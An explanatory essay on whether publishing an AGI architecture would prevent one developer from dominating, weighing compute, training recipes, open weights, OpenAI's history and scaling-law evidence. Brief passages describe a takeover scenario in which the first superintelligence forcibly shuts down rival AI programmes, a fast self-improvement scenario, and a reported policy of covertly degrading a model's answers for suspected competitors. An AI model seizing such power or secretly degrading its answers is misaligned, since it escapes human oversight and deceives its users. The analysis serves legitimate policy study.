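# Would broad access to a general-intelligence architecture prevent winner-take-all outcomes in AI development?

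## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and do all the kinds of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about how such a machine would work, and some think that today's leading systems lack a design it would need. One long-standing proposal is to publish that design. Supporters argue that universities, companies and governments everywhere could then build advanced AI, so nobody could use it to dominate everyone else. Critics reply that other parts of building advanced AI cost more than the design, or that the first strong system would outpace the rest even if the design were public.

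People on both sides use "access" to mean anything from reading a paper to downloading a finished model, and "winning" to mean anything from topping a league table to ruling the world. Distinguishing these meanings resolves some, but not all, of the disagreement.

### What a builder needs

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, programs in which many layers of simple units pass signals to one another. They learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The architecture of such a system is its design, meaning its components, how they connect and how it learns. Most current systems use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words that most affect a sentence's meaning.

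A transformer is useless until it is trained. During training, the developer feeds it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units in response to its mistakes. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

To get from an architecture to good weights, a builder also needs data, compute, skilled staff and a training recipe. Compute is the processing capacity for experimenting with, training and running AI, and analysts often count it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. A training recipe is the practical knowledge that makes an architecture work at scale, such as the settings, the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together. Acquiring the data, labour and compute to build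 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time and the developers that build them. It keeps moving, so a model can be very capable and still be behind it.

These ingredients differ sharply in how easily they spread. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) contrasts algorithms and data with compute. Once someone has downloaded a paper or a published dataset, anyone can reshare it at almost no cost, even if the original host takes it down. In the 1970s the United States tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A chip busy with one user's calculation, however, cannot run another's, and whoever possesses the chip can disconnect everyone else. When the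 paper was written, even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders of chips.

The recipe falls somewhere in between. Once written down, it is as easy to copy as an architecture, but developers keep much of it to themselves. Rediscovering it takes compute, because often the only way to learn whether a technique works at scale is to try it at scale. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. Even followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that can read everything their rivals publish, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. So a developer that gets an architecture without its recipe still has to spend a large and rather unpredictable amount on experiments.

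Nobody can copy a skilled researcher either, but a rival can hire one away and get a good part of the recipe too. According to Epoch AI, researchers move in both directions between rich and poor developers, though the rich can outbid the poor. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for purchasing power. It is hard to say how much this matters because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, talent is harder to count than chips. Any claim about who has "enough" talent therefore deserves less confidence than a claim about hardware.

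### Degrees of access

Bostrom (2017) observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness has several dimensions, each with its own degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the ways of releasing a finished system into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. For the spread of advanced AI, the useful question about any release is what the recipient still has to buy. Five cases cover most releases.

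| What the owner provides | What the recipient can do | What the recipient still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use of the owner's model | Send requests and get answers, on the owner's terms | Every request, for as long as the owner allows it |
| A published idea | Rebuild the architecture | Programming, the search for a recipe, data, training, running costs |
| Working code, without weights | Start training a copy | Missing parts of the recipe, data, training, running costs |
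| The full recipe | Train a comparable model without most of the trial and error | The training run, any data the owner withheld, running costs |
| Downloadable weights | Run and adapt the finished model | Running costs, and any further training |

The last row differs from the others by a large sum of money. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) estimates that training the largest version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta released that year, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Running it took two rented chips at about $4 an hour in total, or between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt. Even at 6 cents a prompt, $1.7 million would pay for about 28 million prompts. The model and the prices are now old, but they show that releasing weights spares others the cost of training.

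Broad access doesn't remove every barrier to competition. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, but serving thousands of users may take thousands, so a recipient who wants to compete with the original developer for customers needs access to a data centre.

The release of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 was close to a natural experiment on the difference between access to a model's code and access to its weights. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved individually. Anyone else who wanted the model had to pay to train it, and according to Seger and colleagues, only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford to train frontier models. Within about a week of the release, somebody leaked the weights, and outsiders then needed only a download and a suitable computer.

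A release of weights also contains the architecture. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. Such releases usually leave out the training pipeline and the datasets, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which is why "open-weight" is a better name for most of them than "open source". A recipient can therefore use and modify the model without learning how to make the next one.

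Much of the recent evidence on the spread of AI concerns trained models whose weights were released, so the recipients did not have to pay for the training. Even if capability spread widely that way, publishing an architecture alone might not have done as much. It is safer to infer that if a few developers stay far ahead even while others give away finished models, giving away only the design is unlikely to stop them. This could still be wrong if a new architecture were very cheap to train.

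Neither kind of release can be undone. Bengio and colleagues note that a hosting site can delete a model's weights but not the copies people have already made, and a published idea is even harder to withdraw.

### What counts as winning

In one sense of "winner-take-all", a single developer takes the lead in capability and the others never catch up. Much of the case for racing to build AI first assumes that an early lead will last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Durable Lead Assumption" and disputes it, arguing that advantages in AI have tended to erode quickly.

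Market dominance is a different outcome, in which one company supplies most of the AI that everybody else uses and can set prices and terms accordingly. It doesn't need the best model, because customers also choose based on price, habit and what comes bundled with the software they already own. Chatham House, a London policy institute, raised this concern in a 2024 essay arguing for open-source AI. It worried that every small business, non-profit and school system might have only one company's offer available.

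The gravest meaning is a decisive strategic advantage, which 

 in the EA Forum's topic guide, *Decisive strategic advantage* (2023), defines as a strategic position strong enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The notion is relative to the time and the rivals: a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how such an advantage could become permanent. The first actor to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, uses it to shut down every other AI programme by force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that anyone will get that far, because the necessary lead may have to be very large and large leads may be hard to establish.

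The three can occur separately. A developer could hold the best models for twenty years and never be in a position to coerce a nuclear-armed state. A decisive advantage might rest on a lead of only a few months, if the holder used it in time, and the holder might have no customers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists control of entire markets and strategic dominance together as possible prizes of the same race. That fairly describes what racers hope for, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. For example, competition law can break up a company but offers no obvious way to restrain a government that has disarmed its rivals.

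Neither side's prediction would be confirmed if four or five developers stayed at the frontier for decades, each too strong for the others to subdue, and no newcomer ever joined them. If they acted together, as a cartel or a military alliance might, the outcome would effectively be winner-take-all. If they kept competing, there would be no single winner, but AI development would not be broadly dispersed either. A hospital could choose among the developers' products, but it would not have the ability to build its own, which the advocates of publication promised.

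### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the case for publishing the architecture runs as follows.

1. The architecture is the scarce ingredient: what stops most institutions from building general intelligence is that they lack the design.
2. The architecture can be copied at almost no cost.
3. Those who have the architecture can obtain the rest, namely the recipe, data, compute and staff.
4. Many institutions will therefore build advanced AI.
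5. Once many have built it, no builder can dominate.

Few people dispute that a published design can be copied, but somebody has to publish it first. Sastry and colleagues expected frontier developers to become more secretive about their algorithms.

Some people still argue that architecture is the scarce resource. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel (2026) argues that transformers may be a useful component of a general intelligence but not its main design, and that the right design should be developed as openly as Linux was. (The essay is also an appeal for partners and capital.) Part of his case is that extra compute has produced smaller and smaller gains over the last two generations of models. Progress overall has not stalled, though. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that scores on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly had risen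 from 28% to 80% in ten months. That doesn't settle how much of the gain came from compute, but it makes a hard limit on progress less plausible.

Byrnes (2025) offers a more radical version in *Foom & Doom 1*, guessing that an AI at human level and speed, built on the principles of the brain, would need about one consumer gaming chip, even to train it from scratch. If so, anyone with the design could afford the compute, and premise 3 would need little further argument. One reader objected that several rival architectures have already matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another answered that these designs might all share a limit that a really different approach would escape. Both readings fit the facts so far. Byrnes's figure remains a guess because nobody has built such an architecture.

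People who think compute determines the winner reject premise 3. They can accept that the design is public and that everyone understands it, but still argue that most institutions could not get the chips. Epoch AI takes roughly this position on today's developers. It argues that copying rivals' methods and training on their outputs both help a follower, but probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute. Chatham House supports openness but partly agrees, calling it prohibitively expensive to create new models. It placed its hopes in adapting existing ones, which is an argument for releasing weights much more than for releasing architectures.

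Premise 4 holds only if institutions have a motive to train their own models as well as the means. An institution that could train its own model might still prefer to rent a better one.

Those who expect the first strong system to win reject premise 5, and their argument doesn't depend on who can afford to build one. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Cheap hardware and a simple design make this scenario worse because they let the jump happen anywhere, and a thousand other capable teams offer no protection if one team gets there a little earlier. Premise 5 holds only if the other teams build their own systems soon enough to affect the outcome. A design can be copied in minutes, but training a frontier model on it currently takes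 weeks or months.

Rejecting a premise does not show that one developer will win. Premise 3 could be false because a few actors control the chips, and those few might still prevent one another from dominating.

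## The case that wide access would spread advanced AI

### OpenAI's founding plan

OpenAI, the best-known attempt to act on this argument, grew out of a worry about Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public largely through a later lawsuit between the two men.

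That December they and several others launched OpenAI, a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The original text limited distribution to what was safe, a condition missing from the version now on OpenAI's site. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, both quoted the original wording, "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

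*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview in which Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought that having many AIs rather than a small number was probably good. Altman wanted AI to be free to everyone instead of "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that their many AIs would hold back the occasional bad actor. He said that if there were only one AI, far stronger than anything else, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

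In the extract in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, Musk also compared widely distributed AI to email and phone apps, which people treat as extensions of themselves, and contrasted it with a "large central intelligence". *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a biography passage in which the founders concluded over dinner that many competing systems would provide checks and balances on one another. Musk therefore wanted OpenAI to be truly open, so that lots of people could build systems from its source code. He told Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

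This argument is more about power than markets, and most of it supports premise 5, that no builder can dominate once there are many. The founders seem at first to have largely taken for granted premise 3, that people with the code could obtain everything else. But according to OpenAI (2024), they realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast quantities of compute, costing billions of dollars a year. The non-profit ultimately raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Musk left in February 2018 and wrote that December: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but limited their returns.

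OpenAI published less as it grew. In its 2018 charter, it said it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason and that safety would become important as models grew more capable.

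OpenAI denies that this broke a promise. In 2024, while Musk was suing it, OpenAI released an email in which Sutskever had told him that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk had replied "Yup". So at least two founders had accepted that the benefits could be shared without the designs. OpenAI chose which emails to release, but this exchange is hard to read any other way.

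In *Our principles* (2026), Altman still describes a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralised way, and still prefers the latter. He now proposes putting general AI in as many hands as possible, without promising to publish how it works. As The Decoder noted, he doesn't offer competing providers as the alternative to concentration, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still describe itself as decentralising. Control of OpenAI has also shifted, with the non-profit ceding almost three-quarters of the company to investors and employees, according to Fortune (2026). Musk still warned in 2023 against a "unipolar world where one company dominates" (Fortune, 2023), but by then his answer was to start a rival company, xAI.

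OpenAI's change of course shows that a promise of future openness may provide little assurance. Bostrom had pointed out in 2017 that a policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can reverse it. The change isn't evidence that shared designs would fail to spread AI, since OpenAI stopped sharing them. But it counts somewhat against premise 3, because people with every reason to believe that code was enough decided within about two years that they needed billions of dollars.

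### Why shared algorithms would bring developers closer together

Bostrom made the argument more carefully than the founders had. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific insights freely. Developers differ in capability partly because some have better algorithms. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same code, the main remaining differences are in compute and data. He therefore expected openness to bring more developers near the state of the art and make it less likely that any one of them would grow powerful enough to monopolise the benefits.

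Suppose a developer has three times its rival's compute and a secret architecture that gets ten times as much out of each chip. Its overall advantage is thirty to one. If it publishes the architecture, its advantage falls to three to one, both over the rival and over any other developer with about as much compute as the rival.

Now suppose that the poorer developer has the secret architecture, which gives it a lead of ten to three. Once it publishes the design, the richer developer adopts it and takes the lead by three to one, so the gap is nearly as large as before.

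Bostrom thought some people should welcome this consequence. Breakthroughs in algorithms are unpredictable, and a small group can make one and keep it to itself. When he wrote, compute was fairly widely distributed between countries, money could buy it, and governments had some ability to control it. He judged that a single company was more likely to gain a large advantage from a critical discovery than from controlling most of the world's compute. Sharing algorithms would therefore bring influence over advanced AI closer to the existing distribution of wealth and political power. Anyone who trusts that mix of governments, existing elites and ordinary people more than whichever laboratory gets lucky has a reason to favour openness.

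That is a much more modest promise than Musk's. It offers protection against a newcomer with a secret, but not against somebody who already owns most of the chips. It also depends on a 2017 judgement about compute that might no longer hold.

Publishing a paper also does less to equalise developers than publishing code. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, pointed out that researchers can struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from the paper alone, because the settings are hard to tune and hardware differs. They get the architecture without its training recipe. Krakovna considered this a safety advantage. She acknowledged that many people justifiably fear one company building AGI and determining its values, but thought releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe. She preferred a compromise in which developers share papers and data more freely than code.

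Bostrom gave several reasons a company might give away its best ideas. Talented researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a company that lets them can hire better people. Copying an idea takes time, which gives its originator a temporary advantage. The originator may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a way to extract ore it already owns. But companies that can't profit exclusively from their discoveries may invest less in making them. Bostrom thought that voluntary openness would plausibly speed up progress, but that the effect of requiring it was unclear. OpenAI's decision not to publish GPT-4's architecture suggests that once the stakes are high enough, a developer may prefer secrecy even if it makes recruiting harder.

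### What openness does for small groups

Bostrom also suggested that openness could reduce the advantage of large groups. If all research is closed, each group has to make every necessary discovery and build every component itself. This gives a large group an advantage out of proportion to its size, unless the successful architecture is extremely simple. If research is open, everyone adds to a common stock of ideas and the winner is whoever contributes the last one needed, so a group's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size.

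Suppose that AGI requires two separate discoveries, and that a group's chance of making each one in a given year is small and proportional to its number of researchers. A group ten times larger than another is ten times as likely to make each discovery, and a hundred times as likely to make both. If somebody publishes one of the discoveries, every group needs just the other, and the larger group is only ten times as likely to succeed.

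By the same reasoning, a group's chance of winning is its size raised to the power *k*, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the groups, where *k* is the number of discoveries each group must make for itself. For example, one group of 100 researchers might compete against ten groups of 10 (these numbers are not Bostrom's). If each group must make two discoveries, the large group's chance of winning is 100²/(100² + 10 × 10²) = 10,000/11,000, or about 91%. If each must make only one, its chance is 100/200, or 50%.

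| Discoveries each group must make for itself | Large group's chance of winning | Each small group's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 99% | 0.1% |
| Two | 91% | 0.9% |
| One | 50% | 5% |

Publishing an architecture leaves developers with one fewer thing to discover. If two others remain secret, such as parts of the training recipe, the large group's chance falls only from 99% to 91%. Most of the benefit to small groups comes when the last few secrets are revealed, so this argument favours publishing nearly everything and gives little support to publishing the architecture alone.

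The calculation has a more basic limit, which is that it shows only who may win, on the assumption that someone will. In the bottom row, the ten small groups have a 50% chance between them, but only one of them can win, and it might then dominate everyone else as thoroughly as the large group would have. Bostrom thought that if powerful hardware were already plentiful and only a final algorithm were missing, openness would make it more likely that a small group gains control of the future.

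### Spread without publication

Advanced AI may also spread even if nobody decides to share it. AI techniques tend to be simple once somebody has found them, and most of the effort goes into discovering which of many plausible ideas work. When one developer demonstrates a new ability, its rivals learn that the ability is possible, and often roughly which ideas to try.

On this view, much of the knowledge needed for AGI may already be public, as a short list of things to try. For example, a system might be able to keep learning and stay on course through a very long task if it summarised its earlier work, stored notes and looked them up, was trained on longer tasks, or was periodically trained on its own history. Any competent engineer can find descriptions of these techniques. Nobody can say in advance which combination will work, but a well-funded team can experiment until it finds out.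 Some specialists foresaw the outlines of today's systems, including step-by-step reasoning and the use of language models as agents, several years before anyone built them.

Secrecy blocks only some of the ways the remaining knowledge spreads. Researchers change employers and talk at conferences. Outsiders may steal a model, or train their own on its answers (distillation). The price of computation also keeps falling. In the extreme case, a developer with no new ideas could write a fairly simple program that imitates evolution in a large simulated world and wait for intelligence to emerge. That would take far more compute than anyone can buy today, but it might become affordable if prices fell for several more decades. A great many people could then build AGI without knowing how to design it.

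This is a strong argument that secrecy alone can't keep AGI in a few hands forever, but it is weaker on timing. Followers may still have to wait until they can spend about as much as the leader did, or until prices fall, and the leader can use that time to build something better or to block its rivals. Cheaper chips may not reach everyone if a few buyers take most of the supply or governments restrict sales.

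If know-how is already widespread, the case for publication is also weaker, because the architecture is not as scarce as premise 1 assumes and publishing it would only speed up a spread that was coming anyway. The prospect of that spread reassures people who fear monopoly but alarms those who fear what thousands of builders might do.

### A design small enough to share

Publication would matter most if AGI turned out to be a compact design that nobody has found yet. Goertzel's proposal for an open, Linux-like project fits this scenario, as does Byrnes's guess that a brain-like AI could train on a single gaming chip. In *Why the future of AI is open source*, Simon (2020) estimated the program's size from the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. Perhaps a tenth of that defines the structure of the brain, so a program of only 75 megabytes might fully represent a newborn's brain. Simon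 considered such a program well within the scope of one development team.

Simon thought that AGI would almost certainly be open source. He argued that open development encourages more people to experiment, which is useful because no one knows the right algorithm, and that it lets the public check that developers keep to agreed standards. He also expected AGI to emerge gradually. That would make the case that wide access spreads advanced AI much stronger, because followers would have time to catch up.

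The 75-megabyte figure, though, is only the length of a description, and it doesn't show how hard the design is to find or how much it costs to run. Cells do an enormous amount of work to turn a genome into a brain, and people then need years of experience before they can design a chip or run a company. The code for a transformer is also short, yet frontier models are expensive to train. A compact design would spread AI widely only if it were also cheap to train, which Byrnes expects it to be.

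OpenAI's early critics pictured AI in much the same way. Alexander opposed OpenAI's openness in 2015. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he wrote that he and others had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, because they didn't yet know about compute and scaling. If that had been right, anyone with an open model could have run a frontier laboratory. Instead, he thinks, the recipients can use such a model but can't improve on it. He now calls himself neutral on open-weight models, and grants that they could help determine whether people own their AI or depend on a few corporations for it.

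### Openness as a remedy today

The current campaign for wide access is mostly about model weights. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The companies argue that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They say open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training one from scratch, which creates competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

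Two days earlier, more than 200 start-ups had warned the US government that restricting access to models from abroad could create a monopoly among AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined the larger letter even though most of their own models are closed. Anthropic did not sign. In a separate reply, summarised in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of authoritarian governments building the stronger models and of people using AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

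Many of the signatories have commercial reasons to want free models. Nvidia sells chips to run them on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out data centres. They are in the position of Bostrom's mining company, which profits from a shared technique because it owns the ore. Their argument may still be right, and their commercial interest gives some reason to expect that companies will keep funding models they give away. But outsiders would still depend on those companies' willingness to do so.

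Besides open weights, the signatories want policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and tools. Those requests make sense only if a downloaded model isn't enough to build the next one. The letter therefore gives weaker support to the claim that many institutions would develop frontier AI themselves than to the claim that open weights would limit market dominance, since a good free alternative limits what any supplier can charge.

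In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, makes the broader case against a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may do advanced research and on what. He gives the example of a policy Anthropic had adopted in 2026 that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic backed down after researchers complained, but Konwinski objected that the company had thought it was entitled to make that decision.

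Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which might have become a closed system run by telecommunications companies. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let different networks communicate, Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it, and whole industries followed. The comparison illustrates the value of shared foundations well, but anyone with an ordinary computer could use those protocols, while Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He also says that universities can hardly get access to systems built on their own discoveries.

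Konwinski therefore proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute, state-of-the-art models, and public and philanthropic money. This fixes the weakest part of the original plan, because publication alone doesn't provide these resources. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest private laboratories, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards new architectures that those laboratories overlook. If the commons published such an architecture, the private laboratories could adopt it too and train it with more compute.

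## The case that compute decides even when everyone has the architecture

Konwinski's research commons could publish an excellent architecture and still fall further behind the private laboratories. People who think compute decides the outcome can accept that architectures matter. They argue that a published improvement also helps the leader, so it can make advanced AI cheaper for everyone without changing who is ahead.

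### From money to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned this argument into a short formal model. A developer spends an amount of money, *i*, on training. The price and speed of chips, which the model represents by the function fₕ, determine how many operations, *b*, that money buys:

b = fₕ(i)

The efficiency of the developer's algorithms, fₐ, then determines what performance, *p*, those operations produce:

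p = fₐ(b) = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. Better chips improve fₕ, and a better architecture or training recipe improves fₐ.

A bigger budget buys a better model, so a graph of performance against spending slopes upwards. Any gain in efficiency lifts the whole curve, which has two effects. A given level of performance now costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget now buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Publishing an architecture therefore can't produce the first effect without the second unless the curve has gone flat, so that better efficiency no longer improves the best models.

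The access effect can be very large. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. But someone with $1,000 in 2021 could buy 200 times as much training as someone with $5.

Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on a training run, a follower can spend $100 million, and some new capability would cost $2 billion at today's efficiency, so neither can afford it yet.

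| Efficiency compared with today | Cost of the capability | What the leader's budget is worth at today's efficiency | What the follower's budget is worth at today's efficiency | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $2 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | Nobody |
| 4 times better | $500 million | $4 billion | $400 million | The leader |
| 20 times better | $100 million | $20 billion | $2 billion | Both |

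After a fourfold gain, the leader can reach the capability but the follower is still well short. After a twentyfold gain, the follower can just reach it too, but by then the leader has ten times as much effective compute and can train something better.

The leader needed efficiency to double, and the follower needed it to rise twentyfold. So the follower has to wait for a further tenfold gain, the same factor as the gap between their budgets. That takes 3.3 years if efficiency doubles every year, or one year if it rises tenfold every year. Faster shared progress shortens the wait but doesn't close the gap in compute.

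The example doesn't produce a single winner, though. Three developers with $1 billion each could all afford the capability at the same moment, and none would have an advantage over the others.

To keep the model simple, Pilz and colleagues assumed that budgets stay constant, that everyone receives every improvement, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leader's advantage. AI companies' investment in compute rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the increase came from the largest investors. Large companies also keep some discoveries to themselves, and a few design their own chips, which they can probably use for less than outsiders pay. The third assumption overstates the leader's advantage, because a follower can avoid the cost of training if somebody releases a trained model's weights.

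Mertens (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated that company-specific effects, a measure of private know-how, explained 14–18% of the differences in performance between language models. Some companies got far more out of the same compute than others, but growth in compute had a much larger effect. If a law forced every developer to publish its methods, the gap between rich and poor developers would probably shrink but remain large.

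### Whether a better architecture helps everyone equally

In the example above, the architecture multiplies both budgets by the same factor. A real architecture might help a great deal in training a huge model but very little in training a small one, in which case publishing it would widen the gap.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on the most important architecture change so far. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one piece at a time while updating a running memory. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million weights and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all tiny by current standards. Both designs were trained on the same collection of web text. A poorly chosen setting can make a good design look bad, so the team searched for the best learning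 rate (how strongly each mistake changes the weights) separately for each design, at eleven sizes.

They then compared the designs by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They subtracted 1.9 from every result to allow for the unpredictability of human writing, which no model could remove. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. These ratios are compute-equivalent gains, meaning how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one.

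The gain grew because the two designs follow different scaling laws. A scaling law predicts how loss falls as compute, C, increases, and here it had the form:

remaining loss = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute cuts the transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. This difference compounds with every further tenfold increase.

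Suppose one developer has ten times as much compute as another and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. If the smaller developer gets the 7.9-fold gain and the larger one the 29-fold gain, the larger one's advantage grows from 10-fold to about 37-fold (10 × 29 ÷ 7.9). These ratios compare how much compute each developer would need to match its transformer's performance with an LSTM.

That illustration exaggerates, because the two gains don't belong to budgets that are ten times apart. The fitted curves put the easier level at about 10¹⁵ operations for a transformer, roughly one second of computing on an H100 chip, and the harder level at about 3 × 10¹⁶. Those budgets differ by a factor of about 27, so the illustration shows a 27-to-1 gap becoming about 100 to 1. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer that uses compute C grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39.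 Since 10^1.39 is about 24, a 10-to-1 gap becomes about 24 to 1.

Even 24 to 1 overstates the gap. Measured in transformer compute, the gap is still ten to one, and the smaller developer has a much better model than before. The larger developer gained somewhat more from the transformer. Its remaining loss used to be 14% below the smaller developer's and is now 19% below it.

Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped models of every size about equally. They built a "retro" transformer by undoing four refinements made since 2017, and its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The only other improvement they found to depend on scale was a better balance between model size and training data. In 2022 researchers discovered that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this saves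 more compute the more a developer has, and at 2023 budgets it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

An improvement that helps only at scale is also hard for a small laboratory to recognise, because it may look mediocre, or even worse than the existing method, in every experiment the laboratory can afford. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that rich developers, by contrast, hardly need good judgement to spot such an improvement. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of a hundred at today's budgets. Researchers in Konwinski's commons might well turn to neglected architectures, but they would still need a lot of compute to find out which were any good.

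Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They calculated that at that scale the switch from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352, and all the improvements they considered were together worth a factor of 3,360. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledged that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap with transformers.

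Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), found scale-dependence plausible but was skeptical of how far the results were extrapolated. Ho was discussing an earlier version of the paper, which gave slightly smaller gains (6.3 and 26) and in which, according to Ho, the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations. An LSTM would need nearly 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach the harder of the two levels, so if Ho is right, even the gain of 26 came partly from extrapolating beyond the data. The direction of the effect seems fairly well supported, since other researchers have also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs, but its size at the frontier is unknown.

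### How much progress comes from algorithms

Before these experiments, the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a scaling law to results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, allowing the same amount of data and model size to yield better performance each year. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023.

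That estimate is less encouraging for followers than it sounds, because the same study attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to growth in the compute developers used, which rose about a million-fold over those years. It estimated that switching to the transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute with its predecessors (with a wide interval from 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

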